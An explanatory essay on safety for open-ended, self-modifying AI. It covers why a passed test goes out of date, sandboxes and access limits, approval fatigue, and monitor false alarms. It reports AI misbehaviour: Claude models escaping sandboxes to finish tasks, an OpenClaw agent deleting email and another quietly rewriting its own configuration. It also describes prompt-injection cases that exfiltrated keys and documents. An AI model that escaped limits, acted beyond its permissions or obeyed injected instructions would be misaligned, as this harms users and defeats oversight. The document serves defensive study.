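# Guardrails, oversight and outside evaluation for open-ended AI systems

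## What open-ended AI is, and why one round of testing cannot settle its safety

Open-ended AI keeps producing things that are new to the people observing it and that they can still learn from. Researchers call these things artifacts, and they can be plans, programs, scientific hypotheses, tools or new versions of the system itself. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce in software the way biological evolution keeps producing new forms. Large language models brought it into mainstream AI research because a model trained on a great deal of human writing can generate variations on a program or an idea and roughly estimate which ones a person would find interesting.

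A company usually tests an AI system for safety before release and treats the result as valid for the product its customers use. If the system then writes new tools or changes its own code, the product in use six months later is no longer the one the company tested.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally defined open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) built an argument about safety on that definition in *Position*. Both papers start from an observer who sees artifacts $A_1, A_2, \dots$ one after another and tries to predict later ones. $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$, and $e(t, u)$ is the observer's average error, or loss, when using that knowledge to predict $A_u$, the artifact that arrives at a later time $u$.

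A system is novel if

$$\text{for all } t < u \text{ there is a } v > u \text{ with } e(t, v) > e(t, u).$$

If an observer stops learning at any point, then for every artifact the system produces afterward, it will later produce another that the observer would find harder to predict.

A system is learnable if

$$e(t, v) < e(s, v) \quad \text{for all } s < t < v.$$

In words: an observer who has seen more of the past always predicts the future better. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

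Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. A screen of random static is learnable for a while, but it stops being novel once the observer knows that the static is uniform noise. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, every switch is a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

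Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Given a stream of aircraft designs, a mouse finds them new but learns nothing, an engineering student finds them new and learns from them, and a far more intelligent alien finds nothing new. For safety, the observers who matter are people. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stops being open-ended for humans when they can no longer understand its artifacts, which is also about when they can no longer give it informed oversight. Open-endedness also depends on how long the system is observed. AdA, an agent trained on a huge space of simulated 3D tasks, showed new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended over one month.

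The formulas are strict because they contain "always", which no finite record can confirm. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which more history is unlikely to make predictions worse. Researchers also have not agreed on one definition. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, traces the disagreement to a practical difficulty: most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system may produce novelty in something they are not measuring.

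### From fixed models to systems that rewrite themselves

A language model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended because, in principle, it cannot surprise an observer who has learned the patterns in that dataset. Hughes and colleagues concede two ways around this limit: companies retrain models on new data, and a model can combine ideas in new ways within its working context. Sheth and colleagues therefore treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and expect weaker forms of the same risks in systems that only partly fit the definition.

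The least open-ended system is a model that answers each request from the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same instructions. With a memory, it becomes an agent whose notes on Monday's work change what it does on Tuesday. More open-ended agents write their own tools or edit their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model carries out a task. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separate changes to the harness from changes to the weights, and note that harness changes are typically faster and easier to reverse. Harness changes can also happen without any change to the underlying model, so a safety test of the model alone would miss them.

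Three research systems differ in what they can change. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model varies a population of programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version and keeps the working ones as starting points for more. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of software repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can also edit the procedure that proposes the improvements.

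It is not settled how close these systems come to the definition. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents one of the "fully open-ended systems", but the developers of Hyperagents used frozen models, fixed tasks and fixed evaluation, and write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Their caution seems right, given the evidence on novelty over long runs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) examines 15 long runs in which language models interacted without a set task, and finds that the wording stayed fresh while the meaning narrowed. Whether those runs seem novel therefore depends on whether an observer tracks words or ideas. On a diversity score, the runs lost only 0.020 between their early and late phases, but human discussions of the same topics scored 0.313 higher. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*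 (2026) replaced the people who once bred pictures together on the website Picbreeder with image-reading models, and leaves the question open until someone tries longer and larger runs.

Commercial systems in 2026 are partial cases. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced on 9 July that every Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve, but the customer supplies the starting algorithm and the goals, so the search has a fixed target. Algorithms that it optimised nonetheless run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The AI companies themselves, with people still in the loop, may be the nearest thing to a working open-ended system. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind,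 credits the faster pace of Gemini development to AI that helps build the next models, and adds that human oversight remains essential. Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems "are not yet widely deployed". None of the systems above has been shown to meet both conditions without limit, though several have memory, self-written tools or self-edited code, which would let their behaviour change after a test.

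### Why a passed test goes out of date

A hypothetical company runs a research agent that takes one million actions a day, such as running a program, querying a database or sending a message. The agent writes its own tools and revises its own code once a week.

If the agent never changed and its work stayed much the same, testers could learn a good deal from a sample. Suppose they check three million actions drawn at random, can recognise harm when they see it, and find none. By standard statistics, they can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one action in a million is harmful. The agent takes a million actions a day, so that still allows for about one harmful action a day. The bound also holds only while the agent and its work stay the same. The agent takes three million actions in three days, but on the seventh day it revises its code, and the bound no longer applies to the version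 that is running.

Sheth and colleagues express the difficulty as a failure of "temporal safety certification". Let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm that a future artifact does, zero or more. Its risk, as the observer estimates it at time $t$, is the expected harm given what the observer then knows, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance:

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails when

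$$\exists t < t' < t^* : \;\; R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

An open-ended system's earlier artifacts can fall within a risk limit that its later ones exceed. Say the company accepts an expected loss of up to $10,000 for each tool that the research agent writes. In week 1 it estimates an expected loss of $500 from a week-2 tool, since those tools will be small variations on familiar ones. By week 30 the agent may be writing tools that handle passwords or start other agents, and the estimate for one of those is $40,000. The week-2 tools are within the limit, but that is no evidence that the week-30 tools will be.

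Both estimates in the formula use the same knowledge, $M_t$. The formula therefore describes a company that could have known better, because its own week-1 estimate for week 30 was already too high. The formula does not cover a worse mistake, in which the company's week-1 estimate of the damage from the week-30 tools is also $500, and it learns in week 29 that $40,000 was closer to the truth. Novelty makes this mistake easier to make, because someone with only week-1 knowledge predicts the late tools badly, and it is hard to estimate the damage a tool could do without knowing what the tool will be.

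The argument also assumes that some of the later artifacts are harmful and that the system can reach them, neither of which follows from the definition. A program that composes ever stranger chess problems could be novel and learnable forever without hurting anybody. In a parallel argument about alignment, the match between what a system does and what people value, Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply failure and that an account of human values must be added. The harm function $h$ must also be specified separately from the definition. The chess composer differs from the research agent mostly in what it has access to, which is why proposals to confine exploration to regions that people already consider safe get so much attention.

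The formula also applies to systems that are not open-ended. An ordinary chatbot will give some answers below any given threshold and some above it. But its testers can sample the kinds of answers customers will get later, while testers of an open-ended system cannot, because those later kinds do not exist yet.

The argument also doesn't show how often to test. The novelty condition requires only that some later artifact be harder to predict, even slightly. Prediction errors that rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on always satisfy it, and so do errors that double every week. A company might reasonably test once a year in the first case, but might need to test after every revision in the second. Learnability gives a reason to expect repeated testing to help, since a tester who has followed the agent up to week 29 predicts week 30 better than one who stopped in week 1. But better predictions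 don't necessarily lead to better judgments of harm, because a tester can understand the agent's tools and still overlook what an attacker would do with them.

### Creativity against control

The worry predates language-model agents. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described the tension between creativity and control, and believed they were the first to examine how open-ended search bears on AI safety. They attributed the tension to the designer's indirect influence over the results. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, whereas in open-ended search the designer sets up conditions that seem likely to produce something good, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy. The resulting agents may also have drives of their own. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and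 reproduction but produced people who want sugar and use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations, but they did not conclude that control is hopeless. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes within 30 generations, while the cane toads that people released in Australia wrecked ecosystems and failed to solve the original pest problem. The researchers proposed experiments, such as splitting one search into several copies partway through and measuring how far the copies drift apart.

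Sheth and colleagues widen this into seven risks, which they number R1 to R7:

- R1, unpredictability. Later artifacts become harder to foresee, including the harmful ones.
- R2, creativity against control. The system changes, so guidance that worked last month may not work now.
- R3, misalignment. Nobody writes the system's values down as an objective. They emerge from the process and can drift.
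- R4, poor traceability. Small early differences cascade, and investigators struggle to reproduce an outcome or find its cause.
- R5, wasted resources. FunSearch, a program-search system, ran for about a million iterations before it found a useful new rule for packing items into bins.
- R6, social and human risks. New artifacts may arrive faster than institutions can absorb them, mislead people, shift their values and leave it unclear who answers for the damage.
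- R7, trade-offs. Speed, novelty and safety cannot all be at their maximum together.

These are not equally well supported. R1 follows almost directly from the definition. R7 is an argument with an illustration, and nobody has derived it as a law. The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite come from OpenClaw, an autonomous agent with a large public following, and show early forms of the problem at most. In one, the agent compressed its working memory, lost an instruction to ask before acting, and began deleting a user's email; the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The second account rests on a post by a vendor, CrewClaw. The email case is serious, but a lost instruction caused it, and that can happen in an agent that is not open-ended.

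### The request to industry

Among their closing requests, Sheth and colleagues ask legislators to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They say companies that deploy such systems must build oversight mechanisms and guardrails and test them rigorously, and should evaluate societal and catastrophic risks together with third parties, universities and governments. The request to companies is two sentences long and doesn't specify how much testing is enough, what outsiders may see, or who decides what to do if the results are bad.

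A sceptic could object that such systems are inherently hard to control, so guardrails will either fail or suppress the creativity that made the system worth running. Sheth and colleagues answer that they do not want to hold back all open-ended research, and that a game or an art project can allow far more free exploration than a laboratory or a robot. This addresses the concern about creativity better than the concern that guardrails will fail, which only tests can settle.

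The company with the research agent is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, whether or not it trained the model. To meet the request, it needs guardrails, which are limits set in advance on what the agent can reach, do or change. These limits determine the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. The company also needs oversight, meaning people or programs that watch the agent as it runs and can correct or stop it. Because the agent takes a million actions a day, most of the watching is done by monitors, programs or models that read the agent's actions or reasoning and flag suspicious cases. After each weekly revision, someone has to decide whether the old test results still apply and keep a rollback ready, so that the company can return to an earlier version if the new one fails. It needs red teams as well, testers who try to make the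 agent or its protections fail, and they have to do this without harming anyone outside the company.

The remaining work, on catastrophic and societal risks, involves people outside the company. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Societal risk is the risk of harm spread over many people or institutions, such as lost jobs or degraded public knowledge. A company that deploys AI has an interest in finding both risks small, and it sees little of what happens to people who never use its product. This is the reason for the call to involve universities, governments and third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the company's systems or examine its safety practices.

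## Limiting what the system can reach and change

The company running an open-ended system can list what the system's tools will be able to reach, even though nobody can list the tools it will write next year. The company first lists everything the system can reach, such as files, databases, accounts, networks and people, and everything the system can change about itself. It then estimates the blast radius, which is the damage the system would do if it did the worst thing its access allows. Finally, it removes access until it could tolerate that worst case.

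Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made the company's Claude models less likely to fail, but the damage they could do grows with every new ability and permission. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier.

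A company has to judge an agent's permissions together. An agent that can read customer records can't leak them unless it can also send data out, in which case it could leak the whole database.

An agent may also be able to change its instructions, its memory, its tools, the code that runs it or the model's weights. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the program around its model without changing the model itself, and the agent's score on a set of programming exercises rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. An estimate of how much damage the first version could do would not have been safe to reuse for the last version.

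Some parts of the system should be off limits to the agent because it can break itself. The agent in *Gödel Agent* (2024) made 100 attempts to improve its own code for solving mathematics problems. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the part that makes improvements, and 14 ended with worse performance than at the start. The code that restarts the agent or restores an old version therefore has to sit where the agent can't edit it. Memory needs limits too, because, as Anthropic warns, a malicious instruction that gets into a memory file loads again every time the agent starts.

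### What each guardrail stops

A process sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on one program, such as which files it may open and whether it may use the network. It keeps a faulty or hijacked program away from the rest of the machine. The program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let it out. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that takes over the simulated computer must still break through the layer underneath, but this extra protection makes the virtual machine slower to start.

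File boundaries limit which folders the agent can see and what it can do there. Anthropic's desktop product offers read-only access, full read and write access, and a mode that allows writing but not deleting. A no-delete rule on a mailbox would have protected the OpenClaw user whose agent lost its instruction to ask first and began deleting email. Users would still need backups under such a rule, since an agent could overwrite a file with nonsense.

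Controls on outgoing network traffic block every connection that the company has not approved. They stop stolen data from leaving and can stop a program from downloading new code. An agent can't steal or misuse credentials (passwords and access keys) that are kept outside its sandbox. The company can instead issue a temporary token with narrow rights and cancel it at any time. These measures follow the broader principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions that its present task requires. For example, an agent that can only read a database is safe to use in many more places than one that can also change live data.

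Spending limits stop loops and runaway searches. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that one journalist used 180 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, while experimenting with OpenClaw. The right limit is hard to choose for open-ended work. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find its packing rule, so a limit of half a million would have stopped the search before the discovery. Spending limits also do little to prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing.

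Human approval suits irreversible actions, such as making a payment, publishing a result or deleting the only copy of a file. It works badly as a general filter. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests, a sign of approval fatigue.

Training and automated checks can make harmful actions rarer but do not reliably prevent them. Anthropic reports that attackers who hid instructions in material Claude Opus 4.7 read succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. An automated check in Claude Code misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Suppose one in 10,000 of the research agent's million daily actions goes too far, and the same error rates apply. Each day, the check would block about 4,000 harmless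 actions and miss about 17 that go too far, and the limits on the agent's access would determine how much damage those 17 could do.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose different guardrails for its three main agent products based on what each product needed to access and how well its users could judge risky actions.

The claude.ai website runs code on Anthropic's servers, inside a sandbox whose files disappear when the session ends. Claude can't reach the user's computer from there, so it can do little damage, but it also has no lasting workspace. Most of the security work before launch went into protecting the servers and isolating customers from one another.

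Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and is of limited use without access to files, commands and the network. Because developers can usually understand the commands it proposes, the first version let Claude read files freely but asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or opened a connection. After users became careless about approving these requests, Anthropic added a sandbox that let Claude write inside the project folder without asking but blocked network access by default. Permission requests then fell by 84%.

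Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't judge a computer command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgment. It put the agent in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords stayed outside. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and kept only the code that Claude runs inside. Anthropic judged that this change had little effect on security. It also moved out the local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software, partly because some had to connect to databases on the user's computer. This leaves administrators to decide which connectors to trust.

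Anthropic disclosed several failures of these designs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports that Claude Code could run code from a downloaded project before the user had said whether to trust the project. Claude Code now reads the project's settings only after the user answers.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction, and Claude sent secret access keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. The model's defences are designed to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the outgoing request, or blocking access to the files containing the keys, would have prevented the leak.

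The Cowork failure is the most useful example for anyone writing a list of approved addresses. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so the service's address was on the list. Outsiders showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on the same service. The filter let the documents through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a checkpoint that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, and the company now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

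A stronger guardrail can make oversight harder. For example, the virtual machine prevented customers' security software from seeing what Claude did inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't let them monitor Claude live.

Anthropic reports that well-tested components, such as virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes, held, while software it had written around them failed. That is a good reason to prefer established tools, though Anthropic does not say how many attacks each boundary stopped. Its account is still unusually detailed. Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, and praises this account as an exception.

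These products do not rewrite themselves as the research agent does. Their nearest equivalent is a tool that runs on someone else's server. Anthropic warns that the tool's owner can change it after the customer has approved it, and suggests trying unvetted tools on fake data first. An agent that revises its own tools every week creates the same problem inside the company.

### Limits on the search itself

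A company can also restrict which artifacts the system tries next. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting complexity or novelty, and setting some rules that the system may never break.

Robotics researchers have tried the restriction to safe behaviour. The robot in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) chooses its next movement only from those that pass a safety rule. A score $\epsilon(s)$ is close to 0 when the robot's state $s$ is at the edge of danger and close to 1 when it is far away. One version of the rule allows a move to a new state $s'$ only if

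$$\epsilon(s') > \epsilon(s)\,(1 - \epsilon(s)).$$

A robot that scores 0.9 for distance from danger may move to any state that scores above 0.09, so it can explore freely. A robot at 0.1 has the same limit, so it can hardly move any closer to danger. The rule depends on the score being reliable. A robot's designer may be able to calculate such a score, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how far a new computer program is from a harmful one. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate that distance.

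Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured distance inside the model instead. They trained three small language models for 500 steps with methods in which a model learns from data it generates itself. The models began by refusing 96–99% of harmful requests and ended at about 70–75%. The researchers then identified the internal features on which refusals depended, fewer than 2% of the total. Switching these off in one model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. In a new round of training, they subtracted a penalty from the score that the training tries to raise:

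$$L_{\text{evol}} - \lambda L_{\text{anchor}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{evol}}$ is the ordinary training score, $L_{\text{anchor}}$ measures how far the chosen features have drifted, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models gained as much ability as they did without the penalty.

The result is promising but narrow. The models may refuse up to 18% of harmless requests at the chosen setting. The paper gives that setting as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and refusals reach only about 90% at 0.5 in its own comparison, so it is unclear how strong the penalty should be. The penalty also would not restrain an agent that edits only its harness, because the features inside its model would not drift.

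Complexity budgets, which cap how much each artifact may differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up, are further from practice. Sheth and colleagues cite no trial of one. Some support comes from learning theory. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that accepts changes because they raise its score on limited data. Each change can widen the range of models the agent could become. If the variety of patterns those models can fit has no limit, good performance on the data no longer guarantees good performance on new cases. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human feedback. An agent could satisfy every correction people have given and still misbehave in a new situation.

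The theory concerns guarantees that hold for every possible kind of data. Large neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee, so losing it does not mean that learning will fail. The theory also doesn't give a company a way to measure an artifact's complexity. A limit on the number of changed lines would be easy to enforce, but it would allow a one-line change that opens a network connection.

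Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a budget for mistakes instead. Each proposed change must pass a statistical test, and the allowed chances of error, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$, must add up to no more than a chosen total $\alpha$. If the tests are valid,

$$P(\text{ever accepting a change that is no improvement}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \alpha.$$

A company with a total budget of 5% could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second and so on. By the tenth change it would allow only about 0.005%, so it would need much more evidence and would reject more real improvements. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and have run only a short demonstration. The budget also covers only the objective that the company tests, so a change that makes the agent faster but less safe would pass a test of speed.

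Fixed rules are the simplest of these limits, but they can't be written for dangers nobody has foreseen. Letting the rules adapt can help. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) tested an agent on 1,024 successive tasks and found that updating its safety rules from experience reduced unsafe outcomes by 10.45% and increased task success by 31.45%, compared with a version that stayed fixed. However, *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found that guardrail tools that evolve on their own systematically introduce new weaknesses, and recommends auditing each tool independently. It would be sensible to keep the limits on access fixed and outside the agent's reach, and to let its finer rules change only after someone else has checked them.

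### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that a gain in any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily reduces the third. This is stronger than the claim that all three cannot be at their maximum together. Under the weaker claim, a poorly designed system could still improve in all three, because only a system that already has the best available combination must give something up to improve further.

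Safety measures can make a system safer without making it less capable. Claude Code's sandbox made the agent faster because it asked for permission less often, and safer because it could reach less. A penalty applied to small language models during training preserved their refusals without reducing what they learned. SafeCoEvo's agent completed more tasks with fewer unsafe outcomes.

Other experiments do find a conflict. *SEABench* (2026) gave self-evolving agents and unchanged agents 3,435 attempts each at a set of tasks. The self-evolving agents could do more but had 1,105 safety failures (32%), against 833 (24%) for the unchanged ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Giving them examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused too many harmless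 requests. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues rewarded small models for safe answers instead of penalising internal changes, the models stayed safer but learned less. Safety can clearly suffer when nobody protects it, and some ways of protecting it make systems less helpful or limit their learning, though how much depends on the method.

These experiments mostly measured task success rather than novelty, so they leave that part of the claim largely untested. The chess composer, for example, could become more inventive without becoming less safe.

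The best argument that oversight and output really conflict is that review capacity is limited. If a team can properly examine 100 artifacts a day and the system produces 200, at least half won't be properly examined. The company can slow the system down, hire reviewers or accept weaker checks. It can also limit access so that unreviewed artifacts can do less.

### The OpenClaw registry

OpenClaw's public registry distributes "skills", which are written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell the agent how to do a task. Sheth and colleagues cite the registry as an example of growth outpacing protection. They say that it reached more than 5,400 skills within 60 days and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. But Kaspersky says the 512, eight of them critical, came from a late January 2026 audit of the agent itself, then called Clawdbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills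 were dangerous.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities are a poor measure of security. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, lists 1,309 security reports about the project between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. But Steinberger has an interest in making the project look safe, and the maintainers decided which reports were valid.

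*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives better evidence about growth. The researchers counted 33,399 skills in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained signs of a sensitive power, such as running commands or using the network. About 78% of all listings had no stars or comments from users. The registry's three automated scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the cases that human reviewers thought deserved a closer look. Those percentages come from a pool of only 276 skills, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang conclude that rapid growth strained people's ability to review skills, but explicitly not that it made the registry insecure.

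Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%), then 824 by mid-February, when the registry had passed 10,700 (under 8%). *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely cases among 2,556 (2%). In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, report that automated review judged 0.3% of 67,453 skills malicious and another 37.8% suspicious on 31 May. The suspicious group includes legitimate skills with broad powers or unclear descriptions. These figures do not show a trend, because the methods differ and the registry was removing bad skills along the way.

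Protection improved, but Steinberger writes that tighter security took some features away from ordinary users. In one month, the registry's team also handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

A company that uses OpenClaw can limit the damage from malicious skills without waiting for the registry to solve the problem. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill can have different powers on different computers, because the available tools and files depend on the computer running the agent. For example, a skill can't steal passwords if it has no access to any.

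### The case against limits

Some evidence supports the sceptic's worry that guardrails will fail. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and says more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

An access limit does not require anyone to predict what the system will invent. If the research agent has no access to customer records, none of the tools it invents can leak them. The weak points are the connections the company leaves open and the software that enforces the boundary. The company can inspect and repair both, but it can't promise that the boundary will never fail. For a system that could cause a catastrophe by escaping once, even a low chance of failure may be too high, and the company should not run it with that access.

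Whether strict limits would destroy a system's benefit, as sceptics also fear, depends on its work. A program that searches for better algorithms needs computing power and a way to score the results, and it can do most of its work in isolation. An assistant that negotiates with suppliers has to contact outsiders, so it would be useless in a sealed environment. Sheth and colleagues say that fields such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis may need slower, more cautious exploration.

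### Limits for the research agent

The hypothetical company with the research agent decides it could absorb a loss of $100,000 in a bad week. It finds the agent's current access allows far more damage than that.

| What the agent can reach or change | Worst case now | New limit | Worst case in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live records of 200,000 customers | A leak costing $50 per record: $10 million | Read-only copy of 1,000 records | $50,000 |
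| Cloud computing with no cap | $20,000 an hour for a 60-hour weekend: $1.2 million | $3,000 a day, enforced by the billing system | $21,000 |
| Shared research files | Loss of a year's work: $2 million | Nightly backup outside the agent's reach | One day's work: $5,000 |
| Messages to anyone | No credible estimate | The agent writes drafts and a person sends them | A bad message that the person fails to catch |
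| All of its own code, including its limits and logs | Removal of every other limit | Edits to a separate copy; limits, logs and recovery code stay elsewhere | A broken version that the company replaces |

One failure could cause several of these losses, so the company adds up the ones it has priced, for a total of $76,000. It has not priced the losses from messages, so a person has to send them. If one action in 50,000 needs approval, that person sees 20 requests a day and has time to read each one.

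The limits also apply to every tool the agent writes and every other agent it starts, and they all share the same spending cap. By week 30 the agent may be writing tools that handle passwords, but its environment will contain no passwords. If it needs to download software, the company can copy selected packages to an internal server instead of connecting it to a public site.

The company could try a complexity budget that limits the size of each weekly revision, which might help reviewers. It should not expect this to reduce the $76,000 estimate, because a small revision can be as dangerous as a large one. The estimate also covers only what the agent does inside its own environment. If an employee wants to install one of the agent's programs on the company's payment system, the company has to estimate the blast radius again first, because the program will gain that system's access.

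## Watching the system as it runs, and stopping it

Even within its new limits, the research agent could cost the company $76,000 in a bad week. Oversight gives the company a chance to notice the problem on the first morning and step in. People can approve each action in advance or check a random sample afterwards. A monitor can also read everything, and a cheap one can pass doubtful cases to a more expensive monitor and then to a person.

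### Approving each action, or checking a sample

A reviewer who spends five seconds on each request can approve 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 174 reviewers to handle a million actions in a day. They would probably catch little. Anthropic says approval fatigue set in among Claude Code's users within weeks of launch. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts their approval rate at 97%, up from 93%.

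Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so ordinary users may take more care. But at the testers' rate, the 174 reviewers would stop one or two of every ten harmful actions.

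People review bigger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who no longer approves actions in his own coding but goes back to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude can read files and edit the project without a check, because the developer can review those edits later. A model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. In the testers' study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

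Reading a random sample of actions takes less work than approving every one, but it usually misses rare harm. If ten of the agent's million daily actions are harmful and reviewers read 1,000 a day, they have about a 1% chance each day of seeing one, and would wait about 100 days on average for the first. Sampling works better for common faults. If 1% of actions contained a minor error, reviewers would see about ten errors a day. Sampling also lets the company check actions that its monitor did not flag, which nobody would otherwise read.

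### False alarms

A monitor can read all million actions. Suppose it catches 90% of the ten harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Those error rates sound good, but the people who read the alerts would get nine real ones and about 5,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.005} \approx 0.2\%.$$

Reading the alerts at two minutes each would take 167 hours a day. This would require 21 people, and each would see a real case less than once every two days.

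Sheth and colleagues propose hierarchical oversight, in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass possible problems to more capable supervisors. The company could add a slower, more expensive reviewer model that examines only what the first monitor flags. If the reviewer passes on 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, people receive about eight real alerts and 100 false ones a day. One person can read those in under four hours, and about one in 13 is real. But the company misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one.

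Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower step that reasons about whatever the filter flags. Adding the slower step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test set held only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

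Claude Code can tolerate a 0.4% false-alarm rate because nobody has to read each alarm. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The company could copy this and involve a person only when the agent is blocked repeatedly.

### Monitors that miss the same cases

The reviewer model never sees the harmful action that the first monitor missed, so it can't correct that mistake. If the reviewer would have missed only that same action, it sends people all nine of the other real alerts instead of eight. The day's numbers look better, but people will never be alerted to that kind of action.

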